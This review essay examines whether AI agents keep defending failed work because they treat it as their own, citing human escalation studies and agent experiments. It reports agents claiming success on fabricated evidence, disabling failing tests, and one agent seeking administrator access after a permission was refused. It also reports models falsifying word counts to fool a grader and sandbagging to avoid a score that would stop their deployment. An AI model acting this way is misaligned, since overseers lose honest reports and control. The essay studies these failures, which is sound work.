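Users of coding agents sometimes switch to a stronger model when a cheaper one gets stuck. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026) studied these switches on 500 real software issues, using a cheaper and a stronger model from each of two families. The second model always kept the first model's edits to the code. In one version it also received the whole conversation, with no notice that the model had changed, so the first model's work appeared as its own. In other versions it received a message saying that a previous agent had worked on the task, and it got either a summary of that work or no history.

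The table shows the percentage of issues solved. It includes only issues where the switch happened, so the figures for starting alone differ between columns.

| What the second model received | Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Luna to Sol | Opus 4.7 to Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol to Luna |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full history, change not announced | 69.2 | 67.5 | 65.6 | 81.0 |
| First model's summary, credited to a previous agent | 71.8 | 68.8 | 66.8 | 79.8 |
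| Edited files only, credited to a previous agent | 72.4 | 79.7 | 60.9 | 75.4 |
| Nothing (second model worked alone from the start) | 79.2 | 83.7 | 54.6 | 63.6 |

Strong models did better without the weaker model's history, and weak models did worse without the stronger model's. Ownership by position could explain both results, because a model that treats the history as its own and sticks to it will do worse if the history is bad and better if it is good. But the same pattern would appear if the model simply used the history as information and was misled when the history was wrong.

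The summaries help a little to separate the two explanations, because they keep much of the information but explicitly attribute it to another agent. Replacing the full history with a summary changed the success rate by at most 2.6 points, while removing the history changed it by 3 to 12 points. This suggests that the history's content mattered more than whose history it appeared to be, although a summary also leaves out many of the details that might mislead an agent.

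Ganz and colleagues measured whether the issue was solved, not whether the agent abandoned a failed approach. They also had no case in which a model took over from itself. For the payroll agent, an experimenter could stop the run after the eleventh revision and have the same model continue from two copies. One copy would present the record as the model's own turns, and the other would present the identical record in a user's message as the work of a previous agent. Comparing how often each copy discards the fix would measure the effect of ownership fairly directly. Repeating the test with a record written by another model would show whether actual authorship has an additional effect.

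Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested how agents behave when they take over a simulated investment fund from another agent. The system prompt told each agent to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders pressed it to favour companies with low emissions. All the newer models kept to the profit goal for 30 steps when they ran the fund from the start. The researchers then had them take over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had favoured low-emission companies under this pressure. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved still further from the profit goal, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it.

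In a harder version, GPT-4o-mini had first invested in low-emission companies as instructed and then failed to switch to the profit goal. Most of the models that took over recognised the new goal and put each new budget into profitable shares, but they did not sell the low-emission shares they had inherited, despite explicit instructions in the prompt to use the whole budget, including existing holdings. Only GPT-5.1 reliably corrected this within ten steps.

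This resembles a sunk cost effect in a real portfolio, where an investor makes sensible decisions about new money but is reluctant to change existing holdings. However, the model taking over had made none of the original investments. It received the earlier messages as the history of the run, so it may have treated them as its own, or it may just have copied the pattern of leaving those shares alone.

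Menon and colleagues suspected that models would stick even more closely to their own messages. They had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the goal in the system prompt to low emissions without announcing it. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit. The version of Sonnet that reasons before answering mostly switched to the new goal, and the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Gemini 2.5 Flash had continued a bad course that another model began, but it dropped its own when the instructions changed. This is the opposite of an ownership effect, but the two tests differ too much in their goals, length and reason for changing course to conclude more from the comparison.

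### Agents left to run

Logs of ordinary agent runs contain many examples of agents persisting with something that isn't working. The logs discussed next have no condition in which an agent inherits the failing work, so they can show how common persistence is and what it looks like, but not whether ownership makes agents more likely to persist.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, examined 1,184 failed runs on command-line tasks by seven models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Human annotators marked the mistake that decided each run and the point after which the agent never recovered. In a typical run of 27 steps, the decisive mistake came at step 7. The table shows what agents mainly did once they could no longer recover.

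| Main behaviour | Share of failed runs | Median further steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ran checks that could no longer change the outcome | 28% | 9 |
| Kept repairing the wrong problem | 24% | 21 |
| Gave up quickly | 18% | 2 |
| Repeated essentially the same approach | 15% | 17 |
| Claimed success on fabricated evidence | 15% | 8 |

Agents spent 68% of all wasted steps either repairing the wrong problem or repeating the same approach. The payroll agent's eleven revisions would fit either description. Agents also fabricated success in 26% of the failed runs, usually once the run could no longer succeed. Of these behaviours, fabricating success is the closest to an outright defence of failed work, but an agent trained to complete tasks has a reason to report completion regardless of who made the mistake.

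In many runs, the agent didn't know it had a mistake to defend. In one task, GPT-5 tried to move into a project's folder, but the command failed without an error message, and GPT-5 built an entire website in the wrong place. The first sign of trouble came 21 steps later. Acting on an unchecked assumption, as GPT-5 did here, accounted for 30.7% of decisive mistakes, while continuing despite contrary evidence accounted for only 4.1%. But the 4.1% covers only how runs first went wrong, and agents often ignored evidence later. Before recovery became impossible, agents responded to an error signal in only 37% of failed runs, compared with 92% of successful ones.

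Zhao and colleagues also found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error. Studying only failed runs overstates how often agents persist with a failing approach, because most runs in which the agent changed its approach in time succeeded.

The length of a run is an even less reliable sign of stubbornness. Every agent in *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) took more steps when it failed than when it succeeded, with increases of 14% to 112%. But hard tasks produce long runs whatever the outcome, and agents fail more often on hard tasks, so the extra steps don't necessarily mean that the agents were persisting with a bad idea.

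Mistakes also tend to follow other mistakes. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), a software agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. For agents operating a computer, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. If the payroll agent stores the tax rates in the wrong format, every later function that reads them will be wrong, even if the agent never tries to justify the format. An agent that inherited the same file would probably make the same later mistakes.

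*UltraHorizon* (2025) describes something closer to a habit, called "in-context locking". On very long exploration tasks, agents settled on early assumptions and kept trying small variations of familiar actions. The entropy of one model, GLM-4.5, fell steadily during its runs, meaning that its next-token probabilities became concentrated on fewer options. This is worrying if the agent is working from a wrong assumption, but entropy can also fall because the agent has learned how the task works.

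### Knowing that it isn't working

In some of the clearest cases of agents persisting with failed work, the agent has all the evidence that it should stop, and sometimes says so. Self-justification would be a more convincing explanation if these agents had persuaded themselves that the work was going well.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave eight models software repairs they could have completed, then broke the environment. In one case, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to fix a bug in a folder it had no permission to change. Within five steps, it had seen its edit refused, checked who owned the files and failed to change the permissions. These results were enough to show that only a person could help. It kept trying to write to the folder, tried to get administrator access, disabled the failing test and stopped only when it ran out of steps.

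When an obstacle needed outside help, agents gathered enough evidence to know this in 98.6% of runs, typically within the first ten steps. They still used all 80 steps allowed in 33.5% of these runs, whereas 98.5% of runs without a lasting obstacle finished within the limit. The agents could have ended the task at any time and marked the result as unverified.

An agent that keeps working in a broken environment has no past decision to justify, because the environment caused the failure. Chen and colleagues attribute this persistence to training that rewards agents for finishing tasks. If they are right, an agent would persist just as long in a broken environment that another agent had already struggled with, but they did not test this.

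*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) reports a similar gap in small open models that look up information. They often judged a source's results to be useless and then queried it again. Their judgement of the evidence was not the problem, so an experiment that only asked them to rate it would have missed the persistence. Outside correction doesn't always help either. *Wink* (2026) tried to steer coding agents out of loops and other misbehaviour. The most common reason for a failed recovery was that the agent ignored the correction, which happened in 37% of the failed recoveries the researchers examined.

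### Whose mistake it was

An agent's account of a run does not reliably show who made which decision. *XYEval* (2026) counted how often agents presented ideas as their own, with phrases such as "I think". The count more than doubled when a user's advice was misleading, and some agents adopted the user's false premise as their own intuition. If the payroll agent writes "my diagnosis is that the tax table is wrong", the diagnosis may have come from the operator. A later session that reads this note would then treat the operator's idea as its own past decision.

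Agents may also be less likely to explicitly reject errors presented as their own. According to *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), whether an agent explicitly rejects a wrong claim depends mainly on the claim's role label. The test counted only explicit rejections, and agents often reached the right answer without mentioning the mistake. An agent can therefore stop acting on an error in its own reasoning without acknowledging it.

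*Audit Without Verification* (2026) compared how agents treat their own company's faults and those of other companies, and initially found a large difference. Agents belonging to different companies passed material along a chain, a defect entered at some point, and the agents had to say where it came from. With three companies, GPT agents traced the defect correctly 13.4% of the time when it started in their own company and 44.3% when it started in another. For Claude agents, the figures were 42.5% and 59.6%. One possible explanation is that the agents were covering for their own company.

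The gap depended on the agents' position in the chain. An agent in the company where the defect started is usually close to where it entered. It sees the defect in the material it receives and reasonably blames whoever came before. When the researchers put the whole chain inside a single company, leaving no other company to blame, accuracy still ranged from 5.4% to 97.7% depending on where the defect had entered. At matching positions, the results with one company and with three were nearly the same.

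## What reduces the defence of past decisions

The oldest remedy for escalation in people is to let someone else make the next decision. In 1987 Staw and Jerry Ross advised companies to replace managers partway through a project, or to have different people make the first and later decisions. They also advised telling competent managers of failing projects that the original decision had been good at the time, so that stopping would seem less of a threat to their careers.

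*An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* (Barton, Duchon and Dunegan, 1989) tested both ideas on 123 employees of an engineering firm who had managerial experience. Each imagined running a division that had set aside $100,000 to win a $1 million sale and had already spent $60,000 of it. The client now seemed likely to buy from a competitor. Participants could stop, or spend the last $40,000 on a 20% chance of getting the whole $100,000 back. The scenario attributed the original decision to either the participant or a predecessor, and described it as either good or poor judgement. Participants then gave the lowest chance of success at which they would spend the $40,000.

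| Who made the first decision | Verdict on it | Chose to continue | Lowest chance accepted (average) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participant | Good judgement | 21 of 31 | 29.1% |
| Participant | Poor judgement | 9 of 29 | 48.6% |
| Predecessor | Good judgement | 11 of 28 | 40.9% |
| Predecessor | Poor judgement | 15 of 30 | 39.6% |

Handing the decision to a successor made little difference overall, with 50% of owners and 45% of successors choosing to continue. It seemed to help only when the scenario praised the first decision. Owners who read that they had shown good judgement were the most likely to continue, which is the opposite of the effect Staw and Ross expected reassurance to have.

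Spending $40,000 for a chance at $100,000 pays off on average when that chance is above 40%. The successors' average thresholds were very close to this. Praised owners would have gone ahead at 29%, which is escalation, while criticised owners wanted 49% and would have dropped some projects worth finishing. Barton and colleagues recommend keeping the original managers and presenting poor results negatively, but on these figures that would make the managers too cautious. Individual successors also varied widely, and 26 of 58 took the gamble at 20%, half the chance that would have justified it.

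The two versions differed in wording as well as praise. The version with praise offered a chance to "save the remaining $40,000", and the other asked participants to "accept a loss of $60,000". Prospect theory predicts more gambling with the loss wording, but owners gambled less with it, so the wording probably doesn't explain their behaviour.

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that a handover does little to reduce the defence of a past decision if the successor agrees with the original choice. A database of replications of Staw's experiment records mixed results for a 2022 test of changing who is responsible. Passing an AI agent's decision to a second copy of the same model may be much like passing it to someone who already agrees.

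### Stopping rules and accountability

Another approach is to decide in advance when to stop. Self-justification shouldn't affect a rule written before a project fails, because there is no failure to justify yet. Itamar Simonson and Staw compared several remedies in 1992 and found that people escalated less if they had first set minimum targets that, if missed, would trigger a change of course.

A good rule depends on how quickly failure becomes informative. Suppose half of the payroll agent's first diagnoses are right, each revision based on a right diagnosis has a 30% chance of passing the tests, and revisions based on a wrong one never pass. After $n$ failed revisions, the chance that the diagnosis is right is

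$$\frac{0.7^n}{1 + 0.7^n},$$

which is 19% after four failures and 2% after eleven. A rule to start again after four failures would have saved seven revisions here, but it would also throw away 24% of the right diagnoses. The calculation is the same whoever made the diagnosis.

Simonson and Staw also found that people escalated less when they had to account for how they made their decision, and more when they had to account for its outcome. This makes sense if people escalate to justify themselves. Someone judged on results has a strong reason to rescue a failing project, while someone judged on reasoning can stop and still look competent.

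The finding has not held up well. Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment*, followed the original materials and procedure as closely as they could and found no effect of either kind of accountability. A second experiment, with more participants and a stronger form of accountability, also found no effect. In work on judgement more generally, de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, reject the idea that process accountability is always better, although it improved judgement in some of their tasks. An operator could easily tell an agent that a reviewer will grade its reasoning and ignore the result, but the human evidence gives little reason to expect this to help much.

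### Applying the remedies to agents

The closest an agent can come to handing its work to someone else is to review it in a fresh context. This remedy has the best support of those for agents, because Khullar and colleagues found that models judged their own patches more accurately this way. But an agent may still keep a failing fix after giving it a low rating in a new conversation.

A fresh context removes the leniency an agent shows towards work it sees as its own, but not the misunderstanding that led to the mistake. Using a different model may remove both, if that model doesn't make the same mistakes. The experiments on self-preference offer only weak support for this, because they measured which answer a judge preferred, not whether a second model would stop a failing project sooner.

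Relabelling the work as someone else's is the easiest remedy, but the results conflict. It made Gemma much more likely to change its earlier answers, while Xiao and Yu detected no effect when they relabelled a planted search history. The label can also make a model too harsh, as in the story task by Chae and colleagues. A neutral description such as "a proposed fix" avoids this without misstating who did the work.

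Removing the character's personal stake should help when an agent is cast as an executive with stock options and a tuition bill. Barkett and colleagues did not test the executive without these motives, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The engineering firm results are a reason for caution, because making failure less threatening made owners more willing to gamble.

Fixed criteria for when to stop seem applicable, but the evidence comes from studies that did not compare owned with inherited work. In the software repairs by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, nearly all runs without a lasting obstacle finished within 80 steps, so a limit at that point would have cut off few of them. A rule to stop at the first error would be much worse, because most successful runs in the study by Zhao, Li and colleagues had recovered from at least one error. It is probably safer for the program that runs the agent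 to enforce the rule, since agents sometimes ignore corrections and can always find a reason to try again.

### Telling an agent to look for contrary evidence

An operator could also leave the work with the agent and tell it to look for evidence that it is wrong. Xiao and Yu tested this in their invented document collections, but with a wrong answer that the user suggested. For example, the user asked who wrote a set of tables, said they believed it was Maren Corvane, and asked the agent to check. The documents supported the wrong and right candidates equally often, and the agent had eight tool calls.

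The suggestion lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points for Qwen3-Next and by more than 40 for both GPT-5.6 models, but had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. The affected models failed at different stages. The GPT models' searches returned less evidence for the right answer. Qwen usually found this evidence but often didn't open it. GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 mostly opened it but still got more questions wrong.

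Xiao and Yu then added a line to the system prompt telling the agent to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis before answering. The table shows the change compared with agents that received the same wrong suggestion without this instruction.

| Model | Accuracy lost to the wrong suggestion | Change in accuracy with the instruction | Change in opening contrary evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
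| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | +23.0 | +22.5 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | +30.1 | +1.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | −10.5 | +7.0 |

With the instruction, Qwen opened more of the contrary evidence and gave more right answers, as one would hope. GLM opened hardly any more of this evidence, but its right answers increased by more than the wrong suggestion had reduced them. The instruction must therefore have improved how GLM weighed the evidence or committed to an answer, and may well have helped on questions with no suggestion.

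When told to look for reasons to drop its answer, MiniMax opened more contrary evidence but did worse. This may be because an agent follows the instruction even when its answer is already right. A different instruction, to read at least one source for each candidate answer, barely changed Qwen's accuracy. These tests were exploratory, so the exact numbers matter less than the fact that the first instruction, a single sentence, helped some models and harmed another.

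The tests are weak evidence of whether an agent would give up its own hypothesis. An agent may follow a user's suggestion out of deference, and telling it to look for contrary evidence gives it permission to disagree. Xiao and Yu had some agents state their own hypothesis before searching, which had smaller and less consistent effects on accuracy. They didn't test the instructions on those agents.

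Telling people to look for evidence against their past decisions may not help much, because they may already do so. Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012) ran three experiments on escalation and found that people who got bad news about their decision showed no bias in the information they then looked for.

### Training models to admit failure

Developers can also try to train a model to be honest about failed work. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything uncertain. During training, a separate reward model scores the confession only on honesty, and the score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats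 on a task can therefore keep its reward for the task and earn another for admitting it.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why they expect this to produce honesty even when the reward model is easy to fool. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task honestly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so cheating has the higher expected reward. In the confession, a lie might also succeed half the time. But the model can easily show how it cheated, and if the grader accepts that admission more than half the time, telling the truth has the higher expected reward.

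OpenAI tested this with a grader that was bad at counting words. When asked for sentences of 12 and 18 words, the model learned to write false word counts after them. During training, the grader became worse at spotting bad answers, but the model's confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly every violation.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the probability that the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess was 4.4%. This appears to be a share of all responses, not just the bad ones. If the model had misbehaved in 20% of responses, it would have hidden or missed 22% of its misbehaviour.

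When an agent is defending a past decision, why it fails to confess matters more than how often. Nearly all the missed confessions came from a model that was confused or hadn't noticed its mistake. A payroll agent that knows it disabled a failing test will probably confess, but one that sincerely believes its wrong diagnosis doesn't know it has anything to confess. Self-justification is supposed to produce this kind of belief.

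Barak and colleagues found a related weakness in newer confession training. It made models admit most kinds of bad behaviour more clearly, but not sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. The model often admitted giving wrong answers, but not that it gave them to avoid a score that would stop its deployment. An agent could likewise report that its fix had failed without explaining why it had kept going.

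Confession training updates the same weights that produce the main answer, so it could affect the model's ordinary work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporting in a small add-on that is switched off during the main task.

A model may also lose the habit of admitting failure if training doesn't reward it. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model 20 times on a puzzle that involved combining four numbers to reach a target. The model could report failures at the start, but the training rewarded only correct solutions. The 20 trained versions solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles and admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. The standard deviation of the admission rate was 3.9 times that of the success rate.

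Even tiny differences in how the computer rounded numbers could change the outcome. Feng and colleagues reduced the variation by penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour on failed attempts. The standard deviation of the admission rate fell from 0.189 to 0.089, but the model also solved fewer puzzles. In a larger model with 7 billion parameters, the same penalty cut false claims of success from 27% to 14% of failures, and the model solved slightly more puzzles. Some other model families varied much less in smaller tests, and all these models are far smaller than the ones behind current agents. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that a new version of an agent will admit failed work as often as the previous one did.

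A model that doesn't mention a failure isn't necessarily defending it. Inserting the paragraph break that normally came before a report made the small Qwen model's admissions of failure more consistent, whereas telling the model that a checker had found its attempt wrong did not.

None of this work compares confessions about a model's own answers with confessions about another model's. Barak and colleagues raise the question and suspect that a model may report more accurately on its own answers, because it can draw on the internal reasoning that produced them. If so, making an agent treat its work as someone else's would remove one source of bias but also some of the evidence it needs for an honest report.

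### Responsibility without authorship

The strongest evidence for ownership comes from teams in which no agent took responsibility for the whole project. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues asked Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the test patients, so the models had to choose between meeting the safety target and meeting the cost target. Either one agent did all the work, or a project manager divided it among eight coders running on the same model.

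Teams of agents built less safe programs than single agents did. The share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams of Mythos Preview, 36 lower for Opus 4.7 and 35 lower for Opus 4.6, but only 1 to 5 points lower for two less capable models. Mythos Preview's teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the problem when they did notice, a pattern psychologists call diffusion of responsibility.

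The researchers estimated how much each arrangement improved on the ordinary team across the five models, and how much of that improvement remained after they accounted for testing, noticing and fixing.

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught (points) | Gain not explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
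| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both | 31.8 | 12.0 |

These three behaviours account for 84% of the single agent's advantage, though that estimate may be somewhat high. The model that identified the behaviours from transcripts had already seen how many cases the program missed, which could have influenced it even though it was instructed to rely on quotations. In a second task, building a news recommender, the advantage was smaller, and the behaviours consistently explained part of it for only one model.

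Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system didn't reliably close it either. Appointing one coder as safety lead worked better, though how well varied by model, and the improvement was more reliable when the manager also wrote a document setting out the safety requirements. All the agents were Claude models, and the reviewers ran on the same model as the coders, so review by a different model might still help.

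The safety lead was responsible for the result and could change any file, whoever had written it. It had written only a small part of the program, so its usefulness came from this responsibility and authority rather than from having made the past decisions. The ordinary coders had each written a module, but none was responsible for the patients.

Research on escalation often uses "responsibility" to mean having made the first decision, which hides the difference between making that decision and having control over what happens next. When the engineering firm's employees were asked how far the account's success was now in their own hands, owners and successors gave similar answers, averaging 5.1 out of 7. The successors felt about as much in control as the owners, although they had not made the first decision.

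An operator could try the same combination with the payroll agent. The prompt might say that the agent is responsible for paying everyone correctly, describe the current fix neutrally, and include the reasons for it and the test results. This proposal would need testing against prompts that attribute the fix to the agent or to a previous assistant.

The reasons matter because an agent that treats its earlier work as someone else's can lose useful information. It may retry a diagnosis it has already ruled out, or delete an odd-looking line of code that prevents another bug. In a study by Ganz and colleagues, a weaker model that took over from a stronger one solved fewer issues without the stronger model's history. An agent may also give up too soon. In a study by Doerflinger and colleagues, poker players gave up good hands too soon, particularly when an adviser had placed the first bet.

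An agent also has some duties because it made the earlier decision. If it told the operator yesterday that the tax table was wrong, and finds today that the table was right, it needs to tell the operator that yesterday's message was mistaken. An agent that regards the message as someone else's might fix the code but never correct the message, and the operator may already have changed the tax table.
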